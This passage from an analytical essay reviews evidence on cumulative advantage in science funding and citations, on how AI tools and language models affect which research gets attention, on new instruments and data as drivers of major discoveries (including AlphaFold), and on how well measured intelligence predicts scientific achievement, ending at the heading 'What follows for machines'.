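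A rejection might even have benefits. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average, with 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6%. But the near-miss scientists who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and 16.1% of their papers in the next five years were hits (the top 5% by citations), compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

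Rejection may have driven out the weaker scientists, but that doesn't fully explain why the near-miss group did better. When Wang and colleagues removed the winners with the poorest records until the same share of each group remained, the near-miss scientists still did better. Moving to more novel topics, finding better collaborators and changing institutions didn't explain the gap either, so the researchers suggest that failure taught people something or made them try harder.

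Traag and colleagues also found higher citation rates among narrow losers who applied again, but they think selection is the more likely cause. The removal test can fail to correct for selection. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 losers with the same range of ability. Twenty winners apply again, regardless of ability, but only the ten best losers do. After an analyst drops the weaker half of the 20 winners, the remaining ten will on average rank above about 75% of their original group. The ten losers will on average rank above about 95% of theirs, so they will still look better even though rejection improved nobody.

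Traag and colleagues counted the later papers of all applicants near the funding cutoff, including those who never applied again, and found that narrowly rejected and narrowly funded applicants had similar citation rates. A reviewer of the study added that the setback effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders. It is therefore doubtful that rejection makes scientists better.

The Dutch and American results are compatible because they describe different outcomes for different people. Bol and colleagues tracked later funding and jobs for everyone near the funding cutoff, while Wang and colleagues measured citations per paper among those who stayed in research. A rejected scientist can be less likely to have a research career and still write excellent papers if they do have one. Wang and colleagues also point out that they measured a net effect, so any benefit of failure would have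 to outweigh the advantages of winning to show up in their results.

Early success helps scientists win later funding and positions, but none of these grant studies gives firm evidence that it improves their papers. This fits Sinatra and colleagues' finding that citations per paper don't stay higher after a scientist's most-cited paper.

### What happens to the rest of the field?

An established scientist's advantages can also affect whether other people enter the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with the fields of similar scientists who were still alive. The timing of such a death has little to do with the state of the field, which makes it a natural experiment.

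After a star scientist died, former collaborators published much less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star, many of them new to the field, published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The economists concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field.

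The result suggests that a dominant figure can keep useful ideas out of a field without being wrong or deliberately blocking anyone. But science doesn't necessarily gain when a star dies. The field also loses the star's future work and much of the collaborators' output, and the newcomers might have made equally good discoveries elsewhere.

A field's size can have a similar effect. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already well cited, and the list of the most cited papers changed less. New papers were also less likely to become highly cited. Chu and Evans argue that readers who face too many papers rely on the ones that are already well known, and that so many new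 ideas compete for attention that none can build a following.

Part of the stability of these lists may be a statistical effect. If a paper averages 25 citations a year, chance will typically move the yearly count up or down by about five, or 20%. If it averages 2,500, chance will move the count by about 50, or 2%. Rankings would therefore change less in a large field even if its readers behaved like those in a small one. Chu and Evans also report that new papers in large fields are less disruptive, but longer reference lists could produce that result. The growing share of citations that goes to established papers is harder to attribute to chance or longer reference lists.

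If this account is right, AI agents that write many more papers could make it harder for a new idea to get noticed, even if some of the papers are excellent.

### The case for concentration

Money and attention are limited, so science has to concentrate them somewhere. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* acknowledges that some Matthew effect is reasonable to expect if researchers differ in quality, and that rewarding the best researchers benefits science. The stability of the Q factor supports this. A scientist's early papers help predict the impact of later ones, so a funder who ignored track records would lose useful information.

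Concentrated attention also has benefits. When researchers in a field all know the same few hundred papers, they can check each other's work and build on shared methods. In the music experiment, popularity was an imprecise measure of quality, but the worst songs seldom became popular.

Funding was already highly concentrated by 2018, when *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* reported that 1% of NIH-funded investigators received 11% of research project money and 10% received 40%. We can't judge from those shares alone whether the concentration was excessive. If the top 10% were producing 40% of the important discoveries, for example, the division might be reasonable.

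The argument for concentration is much weaker when the earlier success was nearly arbitrary. Applicants who narrowly won grants in the Netherlands were no better than those who narrowly lost, yet they went on to receive €180,000 more. That difference was 40% of the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked applicants in the study. Funders could reduce this effect and still use track records. Bol and colleagues ask whether funders should stop showing reviewers a list of past awards, and suggest telling narrow losers how close they came so that more of them try again. Reviewers could still judge applicants' earlier papers, which are better evidence of their ability than a grant won by a fraction of a point.

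### Does AI narrow the range of science?

AI could weaken these advantages by giving more people the means to do good research, or strengthen them by drawing everyone to the same problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for signs of both in 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

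Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. The paper and citation ratios probably overstate the benefit of AI, because scientists who write more papers have more chances to use it at least once. Suppose half of all scientists write one paper a year and half write nine, and every paper has the same small chance of using AI. The AI users in a given year would average 8.2 papers and the others about five, even if AI made nobody more productive. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

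To measure the range of topics, they used another language model to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then compared random batches of AI papers with equally large batches of other papers. The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range. Their range was narrower in all six disciplines studied and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

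Citations to AI papers were also more concentrated. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and 1 if a single paper has them all, was 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. And when several papers cited the same AI paper, they cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work around one popular result without building on each other's work. Some of the citing papers were so similar that their authors had probably duplicated each other's research unknowingly.

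The best explanation the team found was the availability of data. Scientists used AI mostly where data were abundant, while a topic's popularity and its priority for funders made little difference. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena often have little data, so they may get less attention.

However, the study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't prove that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it used to. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, and adding them to the rest can't reduce the range of topics the rest cover. Papers that share any single method, such as electron microscopy, might also be more alike than papers in general. Science would become narrower only if AI drew people away from other questions, which the study gives reasons to worry about but doesn't measure.

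*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reported more favourable results. Research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and was cited more in both the short and long term. The results depended on how researchers used AI, and projects that adapted it to a particular field did especially well. Both studies can be right, because papers that are each novel can still cover a narrow range of topics as a group. For example, a hundred papers on protein structure could each contain a new combination of ideas without addressing the rest of biology.

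Most of this evidence also predates AI research agents. Support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, and image-recognition neural networks are among the most common methods in Hao and colleagues' data. These tools need large datasets in a way that an agent reading the literature or proving a theorem does not. The researchers found a similar pattern in papers published since ChatGPT appeared, but they call this result preliminary.

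### Which papers do language models recommend?

Agents that read the literature may favour famous work for a different reason. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Andres Algaba, Vincent Holst and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suggest references for 10,000 papers. The 274,951 suggestions they analysed consistently favoured papers that were already highly cited, across scientific fields. The suggestions fitted each paper's content about as well as its actual references did, and included fewer papers by its own authors.

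A likely reason is that famous papers appear more often in a model's training text, so the model memorizes them better. If scientists then cite the papers it suggests, those papers will appear even more often in the training text of later models. This is the same process as in the urn, except that one model can influence millions of draws at once.

GPT-4o answered from memory in this test, whereas current agents can search databases and read what they find. Searching should help an agent discover obscure papers, but not if the search engine ranks results by citations. A simple test would be to give an agent the same set of papers twice, once with the authors, journals and citation counts and once without, and see whether it chooses different ones.

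### Allocating effort without reputations

Human scientists rely on reputation because they can't read everything. An AI agent can read far more, so it could judge a paper by its content without knowing who wrote it. If an agent abandons a line of work too early, its operators can restart the work from saved records. So agents need not be held back by the discouragement that stopped grant applicants in the Netherlands from applying again after they narrowly missed out.

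AI research agents share limited computing time and laboratory equipment, so they need some way to decide which ideas get more. A rule that favours whatever has done best so far can recreate cumulative advantage, even if the agents have no reputations. Suppose one idea is better than another by one unit, and a single test of either has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. After one test each, the weaker idea will look better about 24% of the time. If the agents then work only on that idea, they may never discover their mistake. Testing each idea four times before choosing would cut the risk to about 8%, but would use four times as much computing or equipment time.

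Designers could also copy the music experiment by letting several groups of agents work on the same ideas without seeing the other groups' choices. If different ideas win in different groups, early luck probably decided much of the outcome, and the losing ideas deserve another look. If the same idea wins in every group, it is more likely to be good, provided the groups run on different models. Testing the idea directly with an experiment would be better still.

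## How often do new instruments and data come first?

An experiment can settle a question only if someone has an instrument that can detect the answer. Galileo saw Jupiter's moons in January 1610, within months of building his first telescope, and he could not have discovered them by reasoning alone. In a 1984 article in *Research Policy*, Derek de Solla Price argued that new techniques for observing and manipulating nature often set off bursts of discovery, and that these techniques owe more to craft than to theory. For example, after Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1800, Humphry Davy used batteries to decompose compounds that other chemists had failed to break down, and isolated sodium and potassium in 1807.

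Price relied on historical examples, which can't show how often tools come first. Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried to count how often they do.

### A count of major discoveries

Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (*Scientometrics*, 2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries. Krauss's *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) describes the list, which contains all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists or discoveries.

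For each discovery in *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) used the main publication to record which methods the scientists had used. Krauss counted a discovery as relying on a new method or tool if the tool was recent and the scientists were the first to apply it to that problem. The category includes microscopes and centrifuges, as well as statistical and mathematical techniques.

In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), a book about the same discoveries, Krauss reports that all the papers relied on a new method or tool. The average gap between the tool and the discovery was 30 years in the 1800s, 21 years in the first half of the 1900s and 10 years in the second half. It has since fallen to 6 years.

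About one in six of the discoveries reportedly involved a serendipitous moment. Krauss argues that these also depended on a new tool. Nobody could have discovered cells by chance without good microscopes, and once these existed, several people could have seen them. Serendipitous discoveries came most often from tools that improve vision, followed by tools that separate substances.

Luck can affect who makes a discovery with a new instrument and, if few laboratories have the instrument, how soon the discovery is made. Suppose each laboratory that owns one has a 2% chance per year of noticing an unexpected effect. If 50 laboratories own one, the chance that at least one notices the effect within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, and within three years it is 95%. If only two laboratories own one, the yearly chance is 4% and the average wait is about 25 years.

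### Could the count have come out differently?

Almost any discovery would probably pass Krauss's test. Scientists used statistical methods in 62% of the discoveries on his list, and any tool is new to a problem that nobody has studied before. A coder who looks for an important method in a famous paper will nearly always find one, because all research uses some method. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traces more than 350 fields to new methods in a similar way, so it isn't an independent check.

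The count also lacks a comparison with ordinary papers. How much a new tool helps to predict a breakthrough depends on how common new tools are in general:

P(breakthrough | new tool) / P(breakthrough) = P(new tool | breakthrough) / P(new tool)

If every breakthrough paper used a new tool and 80% of all papers did too, a paper with a new tool would be only 1.25 times as likely as the average paper to be a breakthrough. If 10% of all papers used one, it would be ten times as likely. We can't tell from Krauss's data which percentage is closer to the truth.

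The shrinking gap is also less informative than it looks. If the number of tools grows by a steady proportion g each year and scientists choose among them at random, the average tool is about 1/g years old when they use it. Growth of 5% a year gives a gap of 20 years, close to Krauss's figure for the early 1900s. The recent gap of 6 years would require growth of about 17% a year, which is implausible, so growth alone can't explain it. But a rule that accepts only recent tools also tends to produce short gaps.

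Nobel committees may also favour methods. Alfred Nobel's will allows prizes for inventions in physics and improvements in chemistry, as well as for discoveries. Of the 533 prizewinning discoveries, 149 were methods or tools. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, half of the chemistry prizes over a 40-year period went to new research methods. A preference for methods would inflate the share of breakthroughs that are tools. It matters less for the other 384 discoveries, where the question is whether scientists needed a tool that somebody else had made.

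Theory-led discoveries need separate treatment because the theory can come before the instrument. Thomas Kuhn distinguished discoveries that theory had predicted from those that nobody expected. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, finds that 53 years of Nobel Prizes in physics fit this distinction. X-rays were unexpected, whereas Einstein's theory predicted gravitational waves a century before the LIGO detectors first registered one in 2015. That discovery came almost as soon as the upgraded detectors were running, so it counts as a success for a new tool, but physicists built the detectors to look for waves that the theory had predicted.

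In Krauss's data, only 5% of the Nobel discoveries, or about 27, were pure theory, involving neither observation nor experiment. They include Roger Penrose's proof that black holes can form and John Nash's equilibrium in game theory. This figure is firmer evidence than the claim about new tools because it doesn't depend on what counts as new. Some of the other 95% of discoverers relied on data that other people had collected. James Watson and Francis Crick, for example, worked out the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray images from Rosalind Franklin's laboratory.

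Even when a tool is necessary, it may not determine when a discovery happens. Physicists had used discharge tubes for decades before Wilhelm Röntgen noticed X-rays in 1895. Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings had accidentally made an X-ray picture of some coins in Philadelphia in 1890, but put it aside because they couldn't explain it.

The first planet found around another Sun-like star is a similar case. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced it in 1995, about two years after their new spectrograph began work. But Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler had been observing stars since 1987 with an instrument of similar precision. They expected planets like Jupiter, which takes 12 years to circle the Sun, so they did not rush to analyse their data. The new planet circles its star in four days. Marcy and Butler confirmed it within days, then found two more planets in observations they already had.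 Krauss is right that other researchers with a similar instrument could have made the discovery, but their expectations delayed them.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how tools, data and a better model can combine. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which biologists need to know to understand what the protein does. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

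The data used to train DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 began with a discovery about X-rays. In 1912, Max von Laue found that crystals scatter them in patterns that depend on how the atoms are arranged. By 1958, John Kendrew and colleagues had used such patterns to work out a rough structure of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. In 1971, crystallographers set up the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive that started with seven structures. Journals later required authors to deposit their structures, and the archive held about 170,000 by the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. Determining a structure is commonly estimated to cost $100,000, so repeating that work would cost about $17 billion.

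DNA sequencing provided a second source of data, the amino acid sequences of huge numbers of proteins whose shapes nobody knew. Evolution leaves traces of a protein's shape in these sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare many related sequences to guess which parts of the chain are close together.

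Researchers also needed a fair test. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Teams receive only the sequences, and independent assessors compare their predictions with the experimental results. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

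where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids placed within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, and the other terms use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% within these limits scores about 84. Because nobody could look up the answers, a high score meant that a method worked on new proteins.

In the decade to 2016, the best teams typically scored about 40 or less on the hardest proteins. The first AlphaFold raised this to nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, which had a new design, reached a median of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall.

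The other teams in 2020 could use the same public structures and sequences, so the data can't explain why DeepMind won by so much. DeepMind had a better model and plenty of computing power. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) tested how much the number of structures mattered, using *OpenFold*, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. Trained on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the usual number, OpenFold was still slightly more accurate than the first AlphaFold, which had learned from far more. However, they did not cut the sequence databases in the same way, and training on the full set of structures gave much better results.

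With less data to learn from, deep learning did less well on RNA, a related molecule that also folds. The Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, and when CASP first included RNA in 2022, the best teams did not use deep learning. Better models can make up for some missing data, but the success with proteins still depended on decades of laboratory work.

In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay about research at Google DeepMind, Kohli describes AI as science's newest instrument. AlphaFold works like one, since biologists now use it to predict protein structures they would otherwise have to measure. But its makers had to train it on structures measured with older instruments.

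### Reasoning with the instruments that exist

A reasoning system that can't build or commission new instruments can still do a lot. It could search archives for things their owners overlooked, as Marcy and Butler did with their own observations. It could also bring a method from one field into another, which Krauss lists as one of four ways to create new methods, along with inventing one from scratch, extending an old one and combining several.

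But the system could not detect anything beyond the reach of existing equipment. If two theories predict the same result to within the error of every available instrument, it could not decide between them by reasoning more about the data. It would have to request a better measurement and wait for someone to make that measurement possible.

In *Discovery tools*, Krauss looks at the ten tools that scientists used most often to make later Nobel-winning discoveries. Their inventors typically ran into a shortcoming in existing equipment and set out to fix it. Arne Tiselius, for instance, worked in the laboratory of Theodor Svedberg, who had built the ultracentrifuge to separate small particles by spinning them. It didn't separate proteins well enough, so Tiselius developed electrophoresis, which separates them with an electric field. The first versions of most of the ten tools were cheap, even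 allowing for inflation.

| Tool | What it improved on | Cost of the first version (2025 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerator, 1929 | Earlier linear accelerators | $467 |
| Electrophoresis, 1930 | Separating proteins with the ultracentrifuge | Under $1,000 |
| Electron microscope, 1933 | Light microscopes, which can't show very small objects | About $2,800 |
| Maser, 1954 | Earlier ways of generating and controlling electromagnetic waves | $5,944 |
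| PCR, 1985 | Slow methods of copying DNA | Under $1,000 |

These figures leave out salaries and the laboratories the inventors already had. Some later instruments cost far more; LIGO cost about $1 billion. Even so, the table suggests that a small budget for parts, and someone to assemble them, could matter more to an AI research agent than better reasoning. Tiselius learned what the ultracentrifuge couldn't do by working with it. Many such limitations are never published, so an agent that only reads papers will miss them.

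Krauss also reports that eight of the ten inventors had degrees in more than one field, compared with 54% of other Nobel-winning discoverers. This is weak evidence, because ten people picked at random from those other discoverers would include eight or more with such degrees about 9% of the time.

AI systems can already help design instruments. Leong (2026) reports in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* that they produce experimental layouts that outperform traditional human engineering. In a 2025 study, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used an algorithm to search for new gravitational-wave detector designs, and found dozens that were more sensitive in simulation than a planned successor to LIGO. But a simulation includes only the physics and noise sources its programmers know about, so physicists would have to build a detector to learn what else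 affects it.

*Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (Nature, 2026), a review of Krauss's book, suggests that helping to design such tools might be AI's most important contribution to science. The case is stronger if scientists already have more ideas than they can test, because faster or cheaper tests would then help more than new ideas. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 researchers in which nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

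### Mathematics

Mathematicians need new tools too, but most of theirs are symbolic. Penrose's proof brought methods from topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, into the theory of gravity. Krauss would count this as a new tool, and Penrose could make it without building any equipment. An AI system can also make such tools by introducing a definition, proving a lemma that makes other proofs easier, or writing a program to search for examples.

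It can also find out quickly whether the tool works. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that in mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution almost for free, often as soon as the system produces it. Methods that generate and score many candidates have therefore improved results on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer.

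Physical instruments have mattered even in mathematics. Around 1960, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used an early computer in Cambridge to count solutions to certain equations, and noticed the pattern behind one of the field's now most famous conjectures. An AI system runs on a computer, so it already has this instrument.

New mathematics can also help make discoveries about the physical world possible. Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein built his theory of gravity on it about 60 years later. Astronomers then had to photograph stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919 to test whether gravity bends light as much as the theory predicts.

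## How well does intelligence predict scientific achievement?

Many scientists usually have access to the same instruments and data, so these can't explain why some discover far more than others. Intelligence is an obvious possible explanation. To find out how much it matters, psychologists have followed thousands of gifted children into middle age, and economists have traced the careers of mathematics contestants and inventors.

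### What the tests measure

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, whether the questions use words, numbers or shapes. General intelligence is psychologists' name for what these tests measure in common, and an IQ score estimates it. Psychologists also distinguish mathematical, verbal and spatial ability. Spatial ability is skill at picturing and rotating objects in the mind.

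Raw intelligence means general reasoning ability apart from a person's knowledge, resources and position. No test isolates it completely, because education helps develop every ability that tests measure, as Wai and Brown (2021) point out in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. The Q factor is an even less pure measure, because reputation and a good laboratory also raise it.

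Much of the evidence on high achievers comes from the SAT, an American university entrance exam with a mathematical and a verbal part. Frey reports in *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn* that SAT scores correlate at up to 0.8 with measures of reasoning ability. Very able 17-year-olds score near the maximum of 800 on each part, so the exam can't tell them apart. Researchers therefore give it to gifted 12-year-olds, whose scores are spread out much like those of ordinary university applicants. Children of that age have learned less of the material, so they have to rely more on reasoning.

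### Ability in the general population

Across the whole population, ability seems to predict creative achievement only weakly. Wai and Brown describe a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Karwowski and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.16 for creative achievement overall and 0.19 for science. Ability therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in scientific achievement. Most of the pooled studies asked people to report their own achievements on a single questionnaire, and errors in such reports make the correlation look smaller than it is.

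Even a weak correlation can matter at the extremes. Suppose ability and achievement both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.19. Someone of average ability would then have a 0.9% chance of being in the top 1% of achievers, while someone with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would have a 2.4% chance.

Wai and Brown find little consistent support for the idea that extra intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 120, a popular belief that Stewart-Williams discusses in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and the reported thresholds varied.

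### Differences within the top 1%

The most direct test of the threshold idea is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in 1971. It has followed more than 5,000 people, most of whom took the SAT by about age 13. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Gregory Park, 2007) looked at what 2,409 of them, all in the top 1% for their age, had achieved at least 25 years later. The table shows the average childhood scores of those who went into science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

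| Later achievement | Maths score | Verbal score |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's or master's degree only | 575 | 450 |
| Patent in any field | 626 | 471 |
| PhD | 642 | 499 |
| Tenure-track post outside the top 50 US universities | 659 | 478 |
| Tenure-track post at a top-50 US university | 697 | 534 |

People with tenure-track posts in these subjects had combined scores averaging 1.09 standard deviations above those of the rest of the sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of this group outscored about 86% of the others. Only 18 people had such a post at a top-50 university, but all of them scored at least 580 in maths, above more than 60% of the sample.

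The balance between maths and verbal ability predicted which field people succeeded in. Patent holders and literary authors had similar combined scores, but the gap between their maths and verbal scores differed by 1.67 standard deviations. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports that spatial ability adds to the prediction. Of the 563 participants it describes, 160 had published scholarly work or secured a patent by age 48. Maths and verbal scores accounted for 10.5% of the variation in what kind of work these 160 had produced, and spatial scores for another 7.5%.

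Universities choose students partly by test scores, so high scorers might do better only because they get into better universities. To examine this, *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) compared people with the same level of degree. In a sample of 1,586, people with higher childhood maths scores were more likely to have a patent or scientific publication than others with the same level of degree, whether that was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern remains after researchers control for the quality of the university.

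Schooling may still explain some of the link. A reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's article quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who objects that 95% of the participants in one of these studies had accelerated their education in some way. High scores could therefore have contributed to later achievement partly because they brought children more help. Wai and Brown describe evidence that such help matters, since participants who had more science and mathematics opportunities before university later earned more doctorates and patents, even after researchers partly adjusted for mathematical ability.

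People with extreme scores were far more likely than the average American to earn a doctorate or a patent, but most didn't become inventors or professors. Lubinski and Benbow report on 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 on the maths or verbal part of the test. About three decades later, 44% had a doctorate, 15% had a patent and 11.3% had tenure at a university or college. The American averages are under 2% for doctorates and 1% for patents.

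Those 320 people had qualified by test score alone. *Identifying and Nurturing Future Innovators in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics* (Benbow, 2012) describes a comparison between people with such scores and 714 graduate students from the top 15 American programmes in science and mathematics. By their mid-30s, 32% of the men and 21% of the women among the graduate students had patents, compared with 18% of the men and 4% of the women in the high-scoring group. The graduate students had already chosen science and shown that they could do it. Many of the high scorers had gone into other work, and a funder can't predict from an early test score who will want to be a scientist.

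Patents and academic posts are also much lesser achievements than breakthroughs. The study's best evidence about breakthroughs is anecdotal. One participant, Terence Tao, won a Fields Medal in 2006, and another won the John Bates Clark Medal for economists under 40.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test than the SAT, and its contestants come from rich and poor countries. Teenagers compete in national teams, and each works on six problems worth 42 points in total. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,711 contestants from 1981 to 2000. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations, after controlling for the contestant's country and the year of the contest. At those rates, someone who scored ten points more than a teammate would publish 29% more and receive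 55% more citations.

A medal might help a teenager win a university place, so the score could predict later success even if talent made no difference. Agarwal and Gaule checked this using regression discontinuity and found no significant jump in later achievement at the medal cut-offs, so the medals themselves don't seem to explain the link.

Contestants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. The publication gap is roughly the same as that between contestants whose scores differ by 16 points, and the citation gap is about the same as for a 19-point difference. These conversions assume that every point is worth the same percentage, but they suggest that country of birth can matter about as much as a large difference in ability, even among people exceptionally good at mathematics.

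The gap may understate the disadvantage. Coaching improves Olympiad scores, so a contestant from a poor country who matched a well-coached rival was probably more talented. Mathematics also needs very little equipment, and talented people in poor countries could fall further behind in fields that depend on expensive laboratories. Some of the missing papers reflect contestants' choice of other careers, which they may not regret, but their work is still lost to mathematics.

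### Who becomes an inventor?

Family background makes a large difference within rich countries too. *The Lifecycle of Inventors* found that American children whose parents were in the top 1% by income were more than ten times as likely to become inventors as those whose parents earned below the median.

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. It also used test results for children in New York City's public schools. Differences in their maths scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from richer and poorer families.

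The team found that exposure to inventors in childhood also mattered. Children who moved to a more inventive area were more likely to become inventors if they moved when young. They also tended to invent in the same technologies as the adults around them. Among people living in Boston, for example, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many medical device companies, in medical devices. A general difference in ability wouldn't explain why people tended to patent in the technologies common where they grew up.

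Girls became more likely to invent in a technology if they grew up where many women worked on it, but not if the local inventors were men. Exposure could therefore help explain why 10.6% of the men in Gregory Park's sample held a patent, compared with 1.3% of the women. The men's combined scores were 0.4 standard deviations higher and their strengths leaned more towards mathematics, but these differences are too small to explain all of an eightfold gap. Interests also differ, and Benbow reports that participants who left science during university did so mainly because they preferred something else.

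Ability plays a larger role in Finnish data. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues combined patent and income records with the IQ tests that Finnish men take when they start military service. As in America, sons of the richest parents were about ten times as likely to become inventors as sons of the poorest. But most of this link disappeared when they accounted for the sons' IQ and their parents' education. IQ also predicted who became an inventor among brothers close in age, who share much of their upbringing.

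The two countries may simply differ, since Finnish universities charge no tuition and Finnish schools vary less in quality. The age at testing also matters. A recruit's IQ score reflects nearly two decades of home and school life, so treating it as a measure of ability alone hides part of the effect of background. A maths test at age eight reflects less of this but is a poorer guide to adult ability. Even in Finland, a high IQ increased the chance of becoming an inventor more for the sons of richer fathers, which suggests that some able children from poorer families never got to use their ability.

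### Two laureates who failed the test

A well-known study of gifted children appears to show that intelligence tests miss great scientists. In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman set out to find the brightest children in California and follow them through life. According to *Developmental and Cognitive Characteristics of “High-Level Potentialities” (Highly Gifted) Children*, the 1,528 children had an average IQ of 150, and none scored below 135. Terman's team tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and rejected both because their scores were too low. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, but nobody in Terman's group won a Nobel Prize.

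The story is weaker evidence than it seems, because Nobel Prizes are so rare. Suppose one American child in 500,000 grows up to win one in science, and children in Terman's range are 50 times as likely to do so. The expected number of winners among 1,528 such children is only 0.15, so the group would probably contain none. A clever child can also miss the cut-off because of test error. If the typical error is five points, a child whose true level is 138 will score below 135 about a quarter of the time.

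Terman's study is also weak evidence that intelligence leads to success. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep on Giving* notes that Terman included few poor children and almost no non-white children. He wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects, which could have improved the careers he was measuring.

### Why ability can look unimportant among scientists

Gregory Park mentions that leading engineering and physics professors often say applicants' maths scores "don't mean much". Nearly all their applicants score in the high 700s. The most common score on the quantitative part of the graduate admissions test was the maximum among the graduate students Benbow describes. If almost everyone has the same score, it can't predict who will do better. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it can hide the effect of an ability even when nobody could succeed without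 that ability.

Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.6 with scientific success in the whole population, and a profession admits only the top 1% by ability. Among its members, the correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is 0.6 and u is the standard deviation of ability within the profession divided by the standard deviation in the population. For the top 1% of a bell curve, u is 0.31, so r′ is 0.23. Ability accounts for 36% of the variation in success in the population, but only about 5% within the profession. An extra point of ability is worth exactly as much as before. The members just differ so little in ability that persistence, luck and good colleagues explain most of the differences in their success.

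Test scores can have zero correlation with success among the people working on a problem even if ability is essential to solving it. If only people in the top 1% of ability can work on the problem, and further ability makes no difference, scores won't predict which of them succeed.

Universities also select for traits besides ability, which can further hide ability's effect. Suppose ability and persistence each take a value of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, independently of each other, and success is their sum. In the whole population, each extra point of ability raises average success by one point. Suppose a university admits only people whose sum is at least 5. Those with an ability of 3 get in with a persistence of 2 or 3, so their average success is 5.5. Those with an ability of 2 need a persistence of 3, so their average is 5. Among the people admitted, an extra point of ability appears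 to raise average success by only half a point.

### What follows for machines

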